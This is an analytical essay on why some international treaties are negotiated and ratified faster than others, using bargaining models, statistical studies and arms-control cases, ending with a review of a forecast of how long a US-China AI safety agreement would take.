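The number of possible pairs of negotiators grows much faster than the number of negotiators. Each of n states can pair with n−1 others, and n(n−1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. Two states form one pair, the 28 states that worked on the Outer Space Treaty formed 378, and the 160 at the law of the sea conference formed 12,720.

Vetoes add a further problem. If all n states must accept a text, and each accepts independently with probability 0.99, the probability that they all accept is 0.99ⁿ.

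| States | Pairs | Chance that all accept, at 0.99 each | Average number of drafts needed | Chance that all accept, at 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| 28 | 378 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| 160 | 12,720 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.0003 |

The fourth column assumes that negotiators keep writing new drafts until everyone accepts one, and that each draft has the same chance of being accepted. Relaxing the unanimity rule even slightly makes a large difference. If 160 states each accept with probability 0.99 and up to four may object, a text passes about 98 percent of the time.

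This toy model leaves out most of what happens in a negotiation. Allies and regional groups often act together, so states do not decide independently. If 160 states formed eight blocs, and each bloc accepted with probability 0.99, all of them would accept 92 percent of the time. The acceptance rate can also change, because drafters revise the text to win over states that object, and a government that blocks a popular treaty alone may suffer politically.

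Most pairs also never bargain with each other. A chair who collects comments on a single text can consult 160 delegations in 160 conversations, which is one reason the law of the sea conference turned to chairmen's drafts in 1975. Neither calculation includes what the parties have at stake. SALT II involved a single pair and took more than six years, while experts from about 60 countries, or 1,770 pairs, wrote the nuclear accident convention in four weeks.

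If states are treated only as potential vetoes, agreement between the superpowers matters surprisingly little. When two of 28 states settle their differences beforehand, the other 26 must still accept, and the chance of success rises only from 0.75 to 0.77. A joint draft must therefore help in some other way, such as by bringing allies along or limiting what other states can reopen.

### Committing to a hard position

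In the standard economic model of group bargaining, which David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989, the players agree in the first round however many of them there are, even if each has a veto. They have a fixed sum to divide. One of them, chosen at random, proposes a division and the others vote. Everyone loses by waiting, so the proposer offers the others just enough to make them accept.

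A bargaining model can explain delay only if the players have some reason to refuse deals that would benefit them. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that negotiators can gain by limiting their own ability to make concessions. For example, a government might publicly announce a minimum demand, so that backing down would be embarrassing, or send a delegate who has no authority to accept less.

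In their model, each round begins with every player declaring the smallest share it will accept. Each declaration then holds with some fixed probability. If a declaration fails, the player has found what Schelling called a loophole, an excuse to be flexible. For example, a country in climate talks might have based its demand on its emissions per person, and new data might then show that these were higher than it had thought. One player, again chosen at random, drops its own demand and proposes a division. If the proposal fails, everyone tries again in the next round, when the sum is worth a little less.

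An example with three players who each have a veto shows how this causes delay. Declarations hold 80 percent of the time, and the sum loses a tenth of its value with every round. In one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own, each player demands about 49 percent. If both other players stick to their demands, the proposer is left with 2 percent. Waiting for the next round is worth about 25 percent, so the proposer refuses. The proposer refuses in 64 percent of rounds, and the players need 2.8 rounds on average to agree.

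Neither player gains by asking for less. To get a deal while the other player held firm, it would have to accept about 25 percent, which is no better than waiting. It would also give up the chance of getting 49 percent when the other player's position collapses.

The same three players would do better if each demanded 35 percent. The proposer would keep 30 percent and they would agree at once. But this moderate equilibrium exists only if declarations hold at least half the time. When they hold less often, a player gains by raising its demand and gambling that the other will have to give way.

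Delay gets worse as the group grows. Under the unanimity rule, the model always has an equilibrium in which nearly everyone must back down before there is a deal. If declarations hold half the time, three players in this equilibrium reach a deal in 75 percent of rounds, while ten players do so in only 2 percent and need 51 rounds on average. Immediate agreement is possible only if the group is small enough and its members' commitments are reliable enough. In an earlier version of the paper, Miettinen and Vanberg (2020) add that long gaps between sessions can make the losses worse. The Geneva disarmament conference had both a large group and long gaps between sessions.

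Majority rule removes the delay completely in this model. A player that demands too much can be left out of the winning group, so the players compete to be included by demanding less. None of them commits to a hard position, and they agree in the first round. The same happens even under a rule that requires all but one of the players to agree.

That result fits a legislature better than a treaty. Legislators who lose a vote must still obey the law, but a government that loses a vote at a treaty conference can refuse to join, as the United States did after the law of the sea vote. Using majority rule to speed up a treaty is safest when the states that stay out are not the ones whose behaviour the treaty is meant to change.

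Miettinen and Vanberg also leave out private information, rival treaties and any benefit from waiting. They acknowledge that other economists have shown that a majority may settle too early when the sum to be divided changes over time, which can make unanimity the better rule. Still, the basic mechanism seems realistic. In December 2002, for example, the World Trade Organization missed a deadline for a decision on medicine patents because a single member blocked consensus.

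### Why a lasting agreement invites delay

Two governments can spend years on a treaty even when they have no other parties to satisfy. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explains this with a model in which states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to enforce it. Earlier theorists, who concentrated on enforcement, argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because each can punish the other later for cheating. Fearon accepts this but adds that caring about the future also makes the terms of the agreement matter more to states, which gives them more reason to hold out for good ones.

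The bargaining stage is a war of attrition, a contest in which the side that waits longer wins. Two states can choose between two agreements. Both prefer either one to nothing, but each has a different favourite. They hold out until one of them concedes, and in the meantime both pay the cost of having no agreement. If they do not settle immediately, the average time to agreement is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

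Here x − y is the gap between the better and the worse agreement for either state, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement. The discount rate, r, measures how much less a state values a benefit that arrives a year later.

In Fearon's example, the gap is 1, each state loses 5 a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The average delay is one year, and the states agree within a year 63 percent of the time. The average delay doubles to two years if the discount rate falls to 5 percent, and rises to five years at 2 percent. Delays lengthen because a patient state loses little by conceding next year rather than today, and it places more value on the long stream of benefits from winning.

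States should therefore settle sooner when the harm from having no agreement is large compared with what they are arguing about, or when the benefits will last only a short time, as when central banks agree to support a currency. Governments disputing a border, by contrast, expect the result to last for generations and sometimes wait decades to settle.

The result depends partly on the assumption that only two agreements are possible. If states can split the difference and each knows how much delay harms the other, they agree immediately in most models. If they do not know this, a state may hold out to show that it can withstand the wait, and long delays become possible again. Fearon also names causes of delay unrelated to attrition, including scientific disagreement, the time a leader needs to win support at home, and the complexity of subjects such as the law of the sea.

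Cold War arms control offers some support for the theory. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military production indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles considered the arms race expensive, but he expected the Soviet Union to give way first.

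The Outer Space Treaty was negotiated much faster than the Law of the Sea Convention. Neither has an expiry date, so how long they were meant to last cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that governments had less to lose by accepting each other's terms on outer space. Neither superpower stood to lose much if the other's wording on visits to lunar bases prevailed, whereas the law of the sea conference was deciding who would control fish, straits and minerals for as long as the convention lasted. High stakes can also make negotiations long when the treaty itself is short. The two superpowers spent about as long negotiating SALT II, which was due to expire at the end of 1985, as it was meant to last.

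Fearon's model also suggests why treaties with light verification tend to be quick to negotiate. States bargain hardest over rules they expect to have to obey, so a rule's exact wording matters less if nobody can enforce it. But weak enforcement can also prevent serious talks from starting, as it may have done between the superpowers in the 1950s, before either had satellites to monitor the other.

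Governments mostly bargain seriously over agreements they think they can enforce, so the record of past negotiations contains more disputes over terms than over cheating. A researcher who looks only at those negotiations could easily underestimate how much verification matters.

Deadlines can shorten a war of attrition if the parties believe in them, but a deadline that governments can move gives them little reason to concede early. Simsek and Yildiz call the tendency to settle just before a deadline one of the most robust findings about bargaining. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, Congress extended that authority when talks on farm subsidies broke down. Negotiators missed the new deadline too, and the round did not end until 1994.

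### Tests on trade agreements

Most statistical studies of negotiating time use a hazard model, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients survive. For treaties, the hazard is the chance that talks still under way will end in agreement during the next day or month. The model estimates how much a feature of the talks, such as an extra participant, raises or lowers this chance. If the hazard stays constant over time, halving it doubles the average length of the talks, but otherwise the relationship is less exact.

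Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), applied such a model to 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the dates when governments announced that they would negotiate and when they reached a deal. The talks lasted 28 months on average.

| Feature of the talks | Estimated coefficient | Change in the chance of finishing in a given period |
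|---|---|---|
| Twice as many members | −0.642 | 36 percent lower |
| Members from more than one region | −0.687 | 50 percent lower |
| Twice as much trade relative to GDP | 0.585 | 50 percent higher |
| Twice the income per person | 0.245 | 19 percent higher |

The third column converts the coefficients into percentages. Three of the coefficients apply to the logarithm of the feature, so the table gives the effect of doubling it. If the effect of membership held at any size, a group of 28 would have about 18 percent of the hazard of a group of two. Extrapolating this to security treaties is risky, but the direction of the effect agrees with the models of vetoes and commitment. The effect also stayed significant in nearly every version of the analysis that included the number of members.

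Moser and Rose also tested whether talks involving the United States or the European Union took more or less time. The estimates pointed towards faster agreement in both cases but were too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. For the United States, the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower hazard of agreement to nearly three times the hazard. A large economy taking part in trade talks also differs from two rivals writing a draft together, so this is weak evidence about superpower leadership either way.

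The study began with the slow progress of worldwide trade talks under GATT (the postwar trade agreement) and its successor, the World Trade Organization. Moser and Rose list nine rounds.

| Round | Started | Participants | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | 1950 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | 1955 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960 | 26 | 22 |
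| Kennedy | 1964 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | 2001 | 153 | more than 123, unfinished in 2012 |

The claim that trade rounds grew consistently longer with the number of participants is not quite right. The Torquay round had 38 participants and took seven months, while the Dillon round had 26 and took 22 months. The agenda also grew as more countries joined, from tariffs alone to subsidies, services and patents. Nine rounds are too few to separate the effect of more countries from the effect of harder subjects.

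In *Seal the Deal?*, Lechner and Wüthrich (2016) looked more directly at the subject matter of 198 trade negotiations since 1990. They compared what each agreement required with what its members had already accepted in earlier ones, across seven areas including services, investment, intellectual property and government purchasing. Because countries choose whom to negotiate with, they first modelled which governments started talks, then how long the talks lasted.

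Democracies finished modest agreements faster than other governments did. This advantage disappeared once an agreement required new commitments on about 19 percent or more of the provisions the study tracked. Lechner and Wüthrich suggest that voters are unsure how unfamiliar rules will affect them, so elected leaders bargain for exceptions. Services, investment, intellectual property and product standards caused the most delay.

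In the published version of their article, talks among democracies took about 279 days longer when the share of new commitments rose by ten percentage points, in a sample where the median length of talks was 645 days. The effect was not significant for other governments. The published list of difficult subjects no longer included standards.

Another result changed more between the two versions. In 2016 Lechner and Wüthrich found that a wide gap between countries' initial positions made talks less likely to start but had no effect on how long they lasted. In the published version, a wide gap also made talks last longer. Both versions use the same 198 negotiations, so the result evidently depends on how the researchers measure the gap and build the model. The finding about unfamiliar commitments is more dependable because it appears in both versions.

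It also fits the security treaties, since the Outer Space Treaty and New START reused terms that governments had already accepted, while the chemical weapons negotiators had to persuade governments to accept new kinds of inspection. But the study's main result concerns groups of democracies, so it provides little evidence about how quickly the United States could reach an agreement with Russia or China.

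### Agreements with an end date

Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested Fearon's argument about lasting agreements. In a random sample of international agreements on different subjects, they compared those that had a fixed end date or a short expected life with the rest. Governments spent twice as long bargaining over agreements with no end date.

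Fearon's theory predicts this result, and the random sample makes it less likely that a few famous cases produced it. But governments choose which treaties have end dates, and they may choose routine subjects on which they would have agreed quickly anyway. If so, adding an end date to a difficult treaty would save much less than half the time.

Bearce and colleagues treat an agreement's end date as a choice for negotiators, who can accept a less durable agreement to finish sooner or bargain longer over one that may last. In their published article, Lechner and Wüthrich found that trade talks were shorter when the agreement let members suspend some of their obligations in difficult times, and longer when it put strict conditions on doing so. In both studies, governments agreed sooner when a bad bargain would have been easier to escape.

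### Great-power proposals

Trade agreements are convenient to study because there are so many, but most involve only a few countries. In *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, Gilligan and Simonelli (2006) built a dataset of 170 multilateral agreements on several subjects, which are closer to the treaties compared here. The dataset records how long each negotiation took, how many states took part and who made the first proposal.

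Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, used 168 agreements to test several possible causes of delay, including the number of parties and how long the agreement would last. The main finding was that when an international organisation rather than a government made the first proposal, talks on security took longer, but talks on other subjects were shorter.

One explanation is that governments trust an organisation's experts on subjects such as health or shipping but want to control anything that affects their armed forces. Another is that governments may leave a security problem to an organisation when they already know they disagree about it. The result compares organisations with governments, so it does not show whether powerful governments are faster than weak ones.

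Two averages from Simonelli's data, which a later forecast of AI negotiations uses among its inputs, allow a more direct comparison. Both cover agreements since 1945 and measure the time from the first written proposal to signature, which is close to negotiating time as defined here. Security agreements proposed by a great power took 3.2 years on average, while all multilateral agreements in the data took 2.9 years on average.

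The first figure is about four months higher, but we would expect it to be clearly lower if great-power leadership generally made treaties quick. This weakens the case for expecting a treaty within a year just because Washington or Beijing has proposed it.

But the first group contains only security agreements, which may be harder to negotiate than other agreements. Great powers could therefore be speeding up these talks and still have a higher average negotiating time. A better test would compare security agreements proposed by great powers with those proposed by other states. The overall average also includes the great-power agreements, which narrows the gap between the two figures.

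Averages can also hide a lot of variation. The three fast treaties took 1.8 years on average, and each took less time than the 3.2-year average, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took almost thirteen years. A few very long negotiations can raise a group's average even when most were fairly short.

The choice of starting date matters even more. Counting the Outer Space Treaty from the Western proposal of August 1957, rather than from Johnson's statement, would raise the average for the three from 1.8 years to 4.7. Researchers who code more than a hundred agreements have to make many such choices, and a difference of four months is small compared with the effect of a single choice.

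Failed negotiations are also missing from the averages, because a treaty that nobody signed has no signature date. In *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, Konken and Lee (2020) traced the investment and trade negotiations that the United States and Canada had started. They found that 33 percent of the investment treaty negotiations and 50 percent of the trade agreement negotiations had failed.

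If security talks fail at anything like that rate, an average of about three years describes only the successful ones. A government that starts talks also has to consider the chance that it will still have no treaty after ten years. Hazard models can account for unfinished talks by counting the time they have lasted so far, but only if researchers include those talks in their data. Moser and Rose's sample contains only signed agreements.

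For the fast treaties, the most important distinction is between a proposal and a joint draft. A dataset that records only the first proposal would not distinguish the Soviet seabed draft of March 1969, which the United States answered with a rival text, from a draft that both superpowers supported.

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote too few joint treaty drafts to provide a large sample. They submitted at least five joint or identical drafts to the Geneva disarmament body. The first was for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature ten months after they submitted identical drafts in August 1967. The treaties on biological weapons, the seabed and environmental modification opened for signature eight, 16 and 21 months after the two governments submitted their drafts. The fifth draft, on radiological weapons, never became a treaty.

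Four of the five attempts succeeded, all within two years, a much better record than the 3.2-year average would suggest. But the count starts only after the superpowers had settled their own differences, which they failed to do in four years of private talks on chemical weapons.

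## Ratification, membership and exclusion after fast drafting

The three fast treaties also entered into force much sooner after signature than the two slow ones, mostly because they required fewer ratifications rather than because they were drafted quickly.

### Thresholds and named governments

Besides setting a threshold, the number of governments that must ratify, some treaties name particular governments that have to be among them.

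| | Ratifications required | Named governments | Further delay | Signature-to-force time | Signature to 60th party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 5 | US, USSR, UK | none | 8½ months | about 3½ years |
| Seabed Treaty | 22 | US, USSR, UK | none | 15 months | about 5½ years |
| Environmental Modification Convention | 20 | none | none | 16½ months | about 16 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 | none | 180 days | 4 years 3 months | under 4 years |
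| Law of the Sea Convention | 60 | none | 12 months | 11 years 11 months | about 11 years |

The last column gives the time each treaty took to gain 60 parties, whatever its own threshold was. The dates for the three fast treaties come from the Dutch Treaty Database's lists for the Seabed Treaty (*Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons*), the Outer Space Treaty and the Environmental Modification Convention.

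By this measure, the Chemical Weapons Convention gained members about as quickly as the Outer Space Treaty and much more quickly than the Environmental Modification Convention. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for entry into force, the Outer Space Treaty would have taken effect in late 1972, nearly six years after signature. The comparison is rough, because fewer states existed in the 1960s and governments may be in less of a hurry to join a treaty that is already in force.

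The Seabed Treaty named the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as depositaries, which gave them control over when it took effect. Twenty-two governments had ratified it by 22 October 1971, but none of them was a depositary. The treaty took effect seven months later, when all three depositaries deposited their ratifications on the same day.

The three governments had done the same with the Outer Space Treaty. Five other countries had ratified it by 12 July 1967. President Johnson had ratified it on 24 May, according to the American record of the treaty, but the United States did not deposit its ratification until 10 October, when all three depositaries did so together. The treaty therefore never bound one superpower before the other.

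The Environmental Modification Convention needed twenty ratifications to enter into force, but they could come from any states. Eighteen governments had ratified it by July 1978, and Laos and Malawi supplied the last two on 5 October. The Soviet Union was already a party, but the United States did not ratify until January 1980, so the convention bound only one of its two main authors for fifteen months.

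The Chemical Weapons Convention could also have taken effect without the two countries with the largest stockpiles. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify in October 1996, which set the treaty to take effect 180 days later. The US Senate consented five days before that date, and Russia joined about six months after it.

Requiring particular governments to ratify works well only if they are willing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, names 44 states that must all ratify before it can enter into force. By April 2026, 178 states had consented to it, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026). It was still not in force because some of the 44 had not ratified.

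### Which states joined

| | Parties | Major states that joined late | Major states still outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 118 | India 1982, China 1983 | none |
| Seabed Treaty | about 90 | China 1991 | France |
| Environmental Modification Convention | 78 | United States 1980, China 2005 | France |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Russia 1997 | Israel, Egypt, North Korea |
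| Law of the Sea Convention | 172 | China and France 1996, Britain and Russia 1997 | United States |

The outer space figure is the 116 parties listed in *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, plus Latvia and Malaysia, which joined in 2025. The environmental modification figure comes from UNODA.

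The two slow treaties have far more members than the three fast ones. One reason is that most countries use the sea and have a chemical industry, whereas few could have put missiles on the seabed or used the weather as a weapon. The superpowers' control of the talks may also have kept some states from joining. France refused to take its seat in the Geneva disarmament committee while the superpowers chaired it, and it never joined either of the fast treaties that came out of that committee. China had no seat there at the time.

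The Outer Space Treaty has the same problem with China. Taiwan held China's seat at the UN in 1967 and signed the treaty in China's name. When the government in Beijing joined in 1983, it declared Taiwan's signature and ratification void.

### The Uppsala study of unratified treaties

Many governments sign a treaty and never ratify it. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) studied this ratification gap during a two-day research event at Uppsala University, using a database of 128 arms control agreements. They counted the signatories that had not ratified each treaty and calculated their share of all signatories. That share was 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty and 28 percent for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

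These figures are somewhat out of date, as the researchers acknowledge. They list 33 unratified signatures for the Arms Trade Treaty, for example, but add that UN records now show 25. The agreements in the database date from 1817 to 2021, according to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026). The 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty would mean that 24 of its 89 signatories had not ratified it. Panama, Colombia and Malaysia have ratified since 2023, which leaves 21, or 24 percent.

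Of the states that signed the Seabed Treaty, 26 percent have not ratified it. The share is 33 percent for the Environmental Modification Convention and less than 1 percent for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Israel alone has signed but not ratified.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues tested whether a treaty's design explains its gap. They counted each agreement's verification mechanisms, checked whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes, and compared bilateral with multilateral agreements. None of these features had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, treaties with more verification mechanisms had slightly smaller gaps, which fits the chemical weapons case.

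The null result counts against the idea that inspections deter governments from ratifying, but it covers only a few design features. It leaves out, for example, the Chemical Weapons Convention's restrictions on trade in listed chemicals with non-members, which gave countries a commercial reason to join. The gap also excludes states that never signed, so France's absence from the Seabed Treaty does not add to that treaty's gap, and neither did China's before 1991.

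The researchers think domestic politics probably explains why governments fail to ratify treaties. They base this on earlier studies and individual cases, and did not test it with the database. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban. In China, they argue, delay comes more from strategic calculation and bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. A long wait also makes it more likely that a new government will take office and change policy.

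This explanation is plausible for the United States, and it would matter for any AI treaty that needed the Senate's consent. It is less convincing for the Outer Space Treaty, which the Senate approved within three months. Most of the signatories that never ratified the treaty, such as Burundi, Haiti and Lesotho, have no space programme. Their governments may have had more urgent business.

Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, offer a different reason why signatures outnumber ratifications. Diplomats who help write a treaty become attached to it and press their governments to sign, but they have little influence over the legislators who ratify it later. Elsig and Milewicz tested the idea on 52 global treaties from 1990 to 2005. States with larger missions to the UN were more likely to sign, but no more likely to ratify.

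An index of domestic political constraints, which measures how many institutions can block a government's decisions, had no significant effect on signature or ratification. Democracies were more likely to sign and ratify, so domestic politics seems to matter, but the number of institutions with a veto is not enough to explain the pattern.

### Who took part in writing space law

The drafting committee for the Outer Space Treaty worked by consensus, and the General Assembly endorsed the text unanimously. Space lawyers have often concluded that the process was unusually inclusive. *The exclusive making of space law* (van Eijk, 2025) uses records from 18 archives to argue that the process shut out much of the Third World.

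The superpowers chose most of the committee's members. They settled on 18 states in 1958, 24 in 1959 and 28 in 1961. Western governments said they were selecting countries for scientific capacity, but in 1959 the United States supported only candidates that had voted to keep Taiwan in China's seat at the UN, and the Soviet Union supported only those that had voted the other way. The committee had no majority-Black member until Chad and Sierra Leone joined in December 1961. Nigeria had been a candidate, but the Soviet Union vetoed it less than 36 hours before the vote, and someone wrote Sierra Leone onto the printed resolutions by hand.

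Members could not always attend. Chad missed all of the 1966 sessions, and Sierra Leone missed half of the Legal Subcommittee's meetings that year. The superpowers set most of the schedule between themselves, and in June 1966 they gave other delegations less than four weeks' notice of the session in Geneva. Chad's representative was also its ambassador to Washington. Many landlords in Washington and New York refused to rent to Black diplomats, which limited how many staff the diplomats' embassies could keep. Van Eijk does not accuse American officials of using this deliberately.

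The committee defined consensus as the chair announcing a decision "unless I hear any objection", so a delegation that was not in the room could not object. About 30 percent of delegates worked in French or Spanish, and several times they received translations of important documents weeks after the committee had approved them.

The drafting itself was even more restricted. The United States consulted Britain, Canada and Australia first and told its other friends less. Neither superpower included India, which had criticised both. In July 1966 the Indian delegate, Krishna Rao, brought his own complete draft treaty to the committee, but Lebanon's delegate persuaded him not to submit it, and no copy has surfaced.

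Most governments first saw the final text in *The New York Times* on 9 December. The General Assembly's First Committee received it on 15 December and approved it the next day. The full Assembly approved it on 19 December.

Because of this timetable, the unanimous vote is weak evidence that every government had studied the treaty and agreed with it. But the vote is also evidence against the view that many of them strongly opposed it. Abstaining would have done a government little harm, and none abstained. Ten years later, 38 governments voted against the Environmental Modification Convention or abstained, so smaller states were sometimes willing to withhold support from a text the superpowers had written. Van Eijk replies that Third World governments in the 1960s depended on foreign trade and aid, and that they had the most to lose if there were no law in space.

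Ratification is a better test than the vote because governments had years to think about it. Eleven of the 21 signatories that never ratified are African. Chad never signed or joined, although it had a seat on the committee, but Niger and Sierra Leone ratified before either superpower did. Few governments have given a reason for staying out, so it is unclear from the record whether they were resentful or uninterested.

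Colombia is an exception. It signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 but ratified it only in 2024, when it declared that it owns the part of the geostationary orbit corresponding to its territory. Satellites in this orbit, which lies above the equator, stay over the same point on Earth. At least ten governments, including the United States and Russia, have objected that the treaty forbids such claims.

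The evidence that the superpowers controlled the process is strong, and much of it comes from their own officials. In 1962 the State Department told its delegates to open the committee's session just before the General Assembly met, to leave less time for debate. The effect that wider participation would have had on the treaty is harder to show. Other states won some concessions, such as the sentence in Article I on benefits for all countries. The most likely additions were a complete ban on military activity in space and binding rules against contamination, both of which India wanted and both superpowers opposed. Either would probably have taken much longer than nine months to negotiate.

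### Whether governments filled in the details later

The UN space committee finished its postponed agreements on rescuing astronauts in 1968 and on liability for damage in 1972, and completed another on registering space objects by early 1975. By the start of 2025, the rescue and liability agreements had 100 parties each, the registration convention had 76, and the 1979 Moon Agreement had 17.

Since then the committee has produced no treaties, only non-binding principles and guidelines on subjects such as satellite images of the Earth, nuclear power sources and debris. None of them bans conventional weapons in orbit or gives anyone the right to inspect a satellite, so the main military gaps in the 1967 treaty remain.

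The parties to the Seabed Treaty promised to keep negotiating but never concluded a further treaty. The Environmental Modification Convention has had two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. Some parties tried to clarify or remove the condition on how serious the effects must be, but they could not reach consensus. The UN Secretary-General later asked the parties whether they wanted a third conference, but fewer than the required ten said yes.

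Governments seem to revisit a thin treaty when the activity it covers grows. Space launches kept creating practical problems such as damage and debris, while nobody was openly using the weather as a weapon. Verification is especially hard to add later. Major powers blocked a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, almost thirty years after the convention opened for signature. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 percent of the 128 agreements in the Uppsala database have no oversight.

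### Why treaties with many members are hard to amend

An amendment to the Outer Space Treaty takes effect only when a majority of the parties, 60 of 118, have accepted it, and then only for those that have. Brian Israel explains in *Treaty Stasis* (2014) why governments rarely try. Once they reopen a treaty, any party can demand changes to other articles in return for its support. Some governments might no longer be able to get even the original text through their legislatures. And if only some parties accept the amendment, states end up with different rules on the same subject.

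Governments also have easier options. If one country wants to remove another's dead satellite from orbit, the two can sign an agreement about consent and costs, while the existing treaties protect any third country that suffers damage. Brian Israel therefore thinks a long period without new treaties can mean the old ones are working.

That argument is reasonable for debris, but it comes from a State Department lawyer who was writing in a personal capacity and whose government was largely content with the existing rules. Van Eijk quotes a critic, María de las Mercedes Esquivel de Cocca, who said in 2004 that a small minority of powerful states were using consensus as a veto because they saw no need for more law.

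A new space treaty would also have to get through a much larger committee. It now has 104 members, 18 of which are not parties to the Outer Space Treaty, according to the Secure World Foundation (2025). Any member could hold up a text, though many take little part. Van Eijk calculates that in an average year since 2009, about 19 percent of members have been absent and another 27 percent have attended without speaking.

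Negotiators can make later changes easier by putting the details in annexes with a simpler amendment procedure. The maritime pollution convention lets changes to its annexes take effect unless enough parties object. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a simpler procedure for its lists of chemicals. In 2019 its parties agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents, and the change took effect the following June. Negotiators had spent years designing those lists, but later governments could update them without reopening the whole treaty.

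The Law of the Sea Convention needed larger changes. By late 1993, sixty states had ratified it, but nearly all were developing countries, and most industrial countries still rejected its mining rules. Governments rewrote those rules in a separate agreement in July 1994. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, the new agreement applied provisionally from 16 November 1994, the day the convention entered into force. Most large industrial countries joined over the next three years, though the United States has not. The agreement still has about twenty fewer parties than the convention, because some states that ratified the convention early never accepted the new rules.

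## Forecasts of the time an AI agreement would need

Oliver Guest, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used the two averages from Simonelli's data in what appears to be the first numerical forecast of how long an AI agreement would take. Guest's best estimate, published in 2023 in *Prospects for AI Safety Agreements Between Countries*, was four years. By late 2026, several forecasters expected AI that could take over AI research to arrive sooner than that.

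### The agreement Guest had in mind

Guest's forecast was for a specific agreement whose essential members would be the United States and China. The agreement would ban large training runs (the computing jobs that produce new AI models) that seemed likely to create a powerful system with goals its developers did not intend. Governments would judge the danger partly by how much computing power a run used. They would check compliance through records kept on AI chips and inspections of data centres, and deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Such an agreement is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention than to the three fast treaties, because it would restrict valuable commercial work and need inspectors.

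Guest counted the time from a "risk awareness moment", the point after which influential people worry so much about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. Such concern could follow a single alarming event or build gradually. Guest thought the agreement would require such a moment among policymakers, and probably the public, in at least one of the two countries. One country might be enough, because its worried government could offer the other concessions on unrelated subjects.

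Even after such a moment, Guest thought serious talks were less likely than not. The United States would probably first agree informally with its allies on what they wanted, since China would not accept limits that left out countries such as Britain. Guest put the chance of this step at 60 percent and the chance that serious talks with China would follow at 70 percent, or about 40 percent for both. Guest assumed that advocates would push hard for the agreement, and based the estimates on personal judgement because there seemed to be no good data on how often proposed agreements come about.

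The four-year estimate applies only if those talks take place and eventually succeed. Assuming success is optimistic, since many of the economic negotiations that Konken and Lee traced had failed.

### Five reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster averages to predict a new one. Guest combined five, weighting each by how relevant it seemed.

| Reference class | Weight | Average time in years | Contribution to the result |
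|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
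| **Weighted average** | | | **4.5** |

These figures are corrected, because Guest's table originally gave the longest time in each class instead of the average. The corrected averages produce the 4.5 years that Guest reported, so the mistake seems to have affected only the table.

Guest then lowered the estimate to four years, mainly because leaders who feared a catastrophe would hurry. The reduction was small partly because even frightened governments might wait to learn which safety measures worked best. The four years also include the months that Guest expected to pass between the risk awareness moment and the start of talks. Guest was 90 percent confident that the true figure was between two and eight years.

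Guest measured the safeguards class differently from the others. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear facilities, and each negotiates its own agreement with the agency. Guest counted from the day a country joined the treaty to the day its safeguards agreement took effect, while the other classes run from a proposal or the start of talks to signature. The safeguards figure therefore includes any time a government waited before negotiating, as well as the time between signature and entry into force.

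This class has a fifth of the weight but accounts for about two fifths of the average. Without it, the average is 3.3 years (the other four contributions, which total 2.66, divided by their combined weight of 0.8). The choice of weights then makes little difference, because the four remaining averages all lie between 2.9 and 3.9 years.

These classes overlap, since every security agreement in the last class also belongs to the one above it. Both averages come from Simonelli's data, which now account for more than 60 percent of the weight. Guest acknowledged that this kind of overlap makes the evidence look more consistent than it is.

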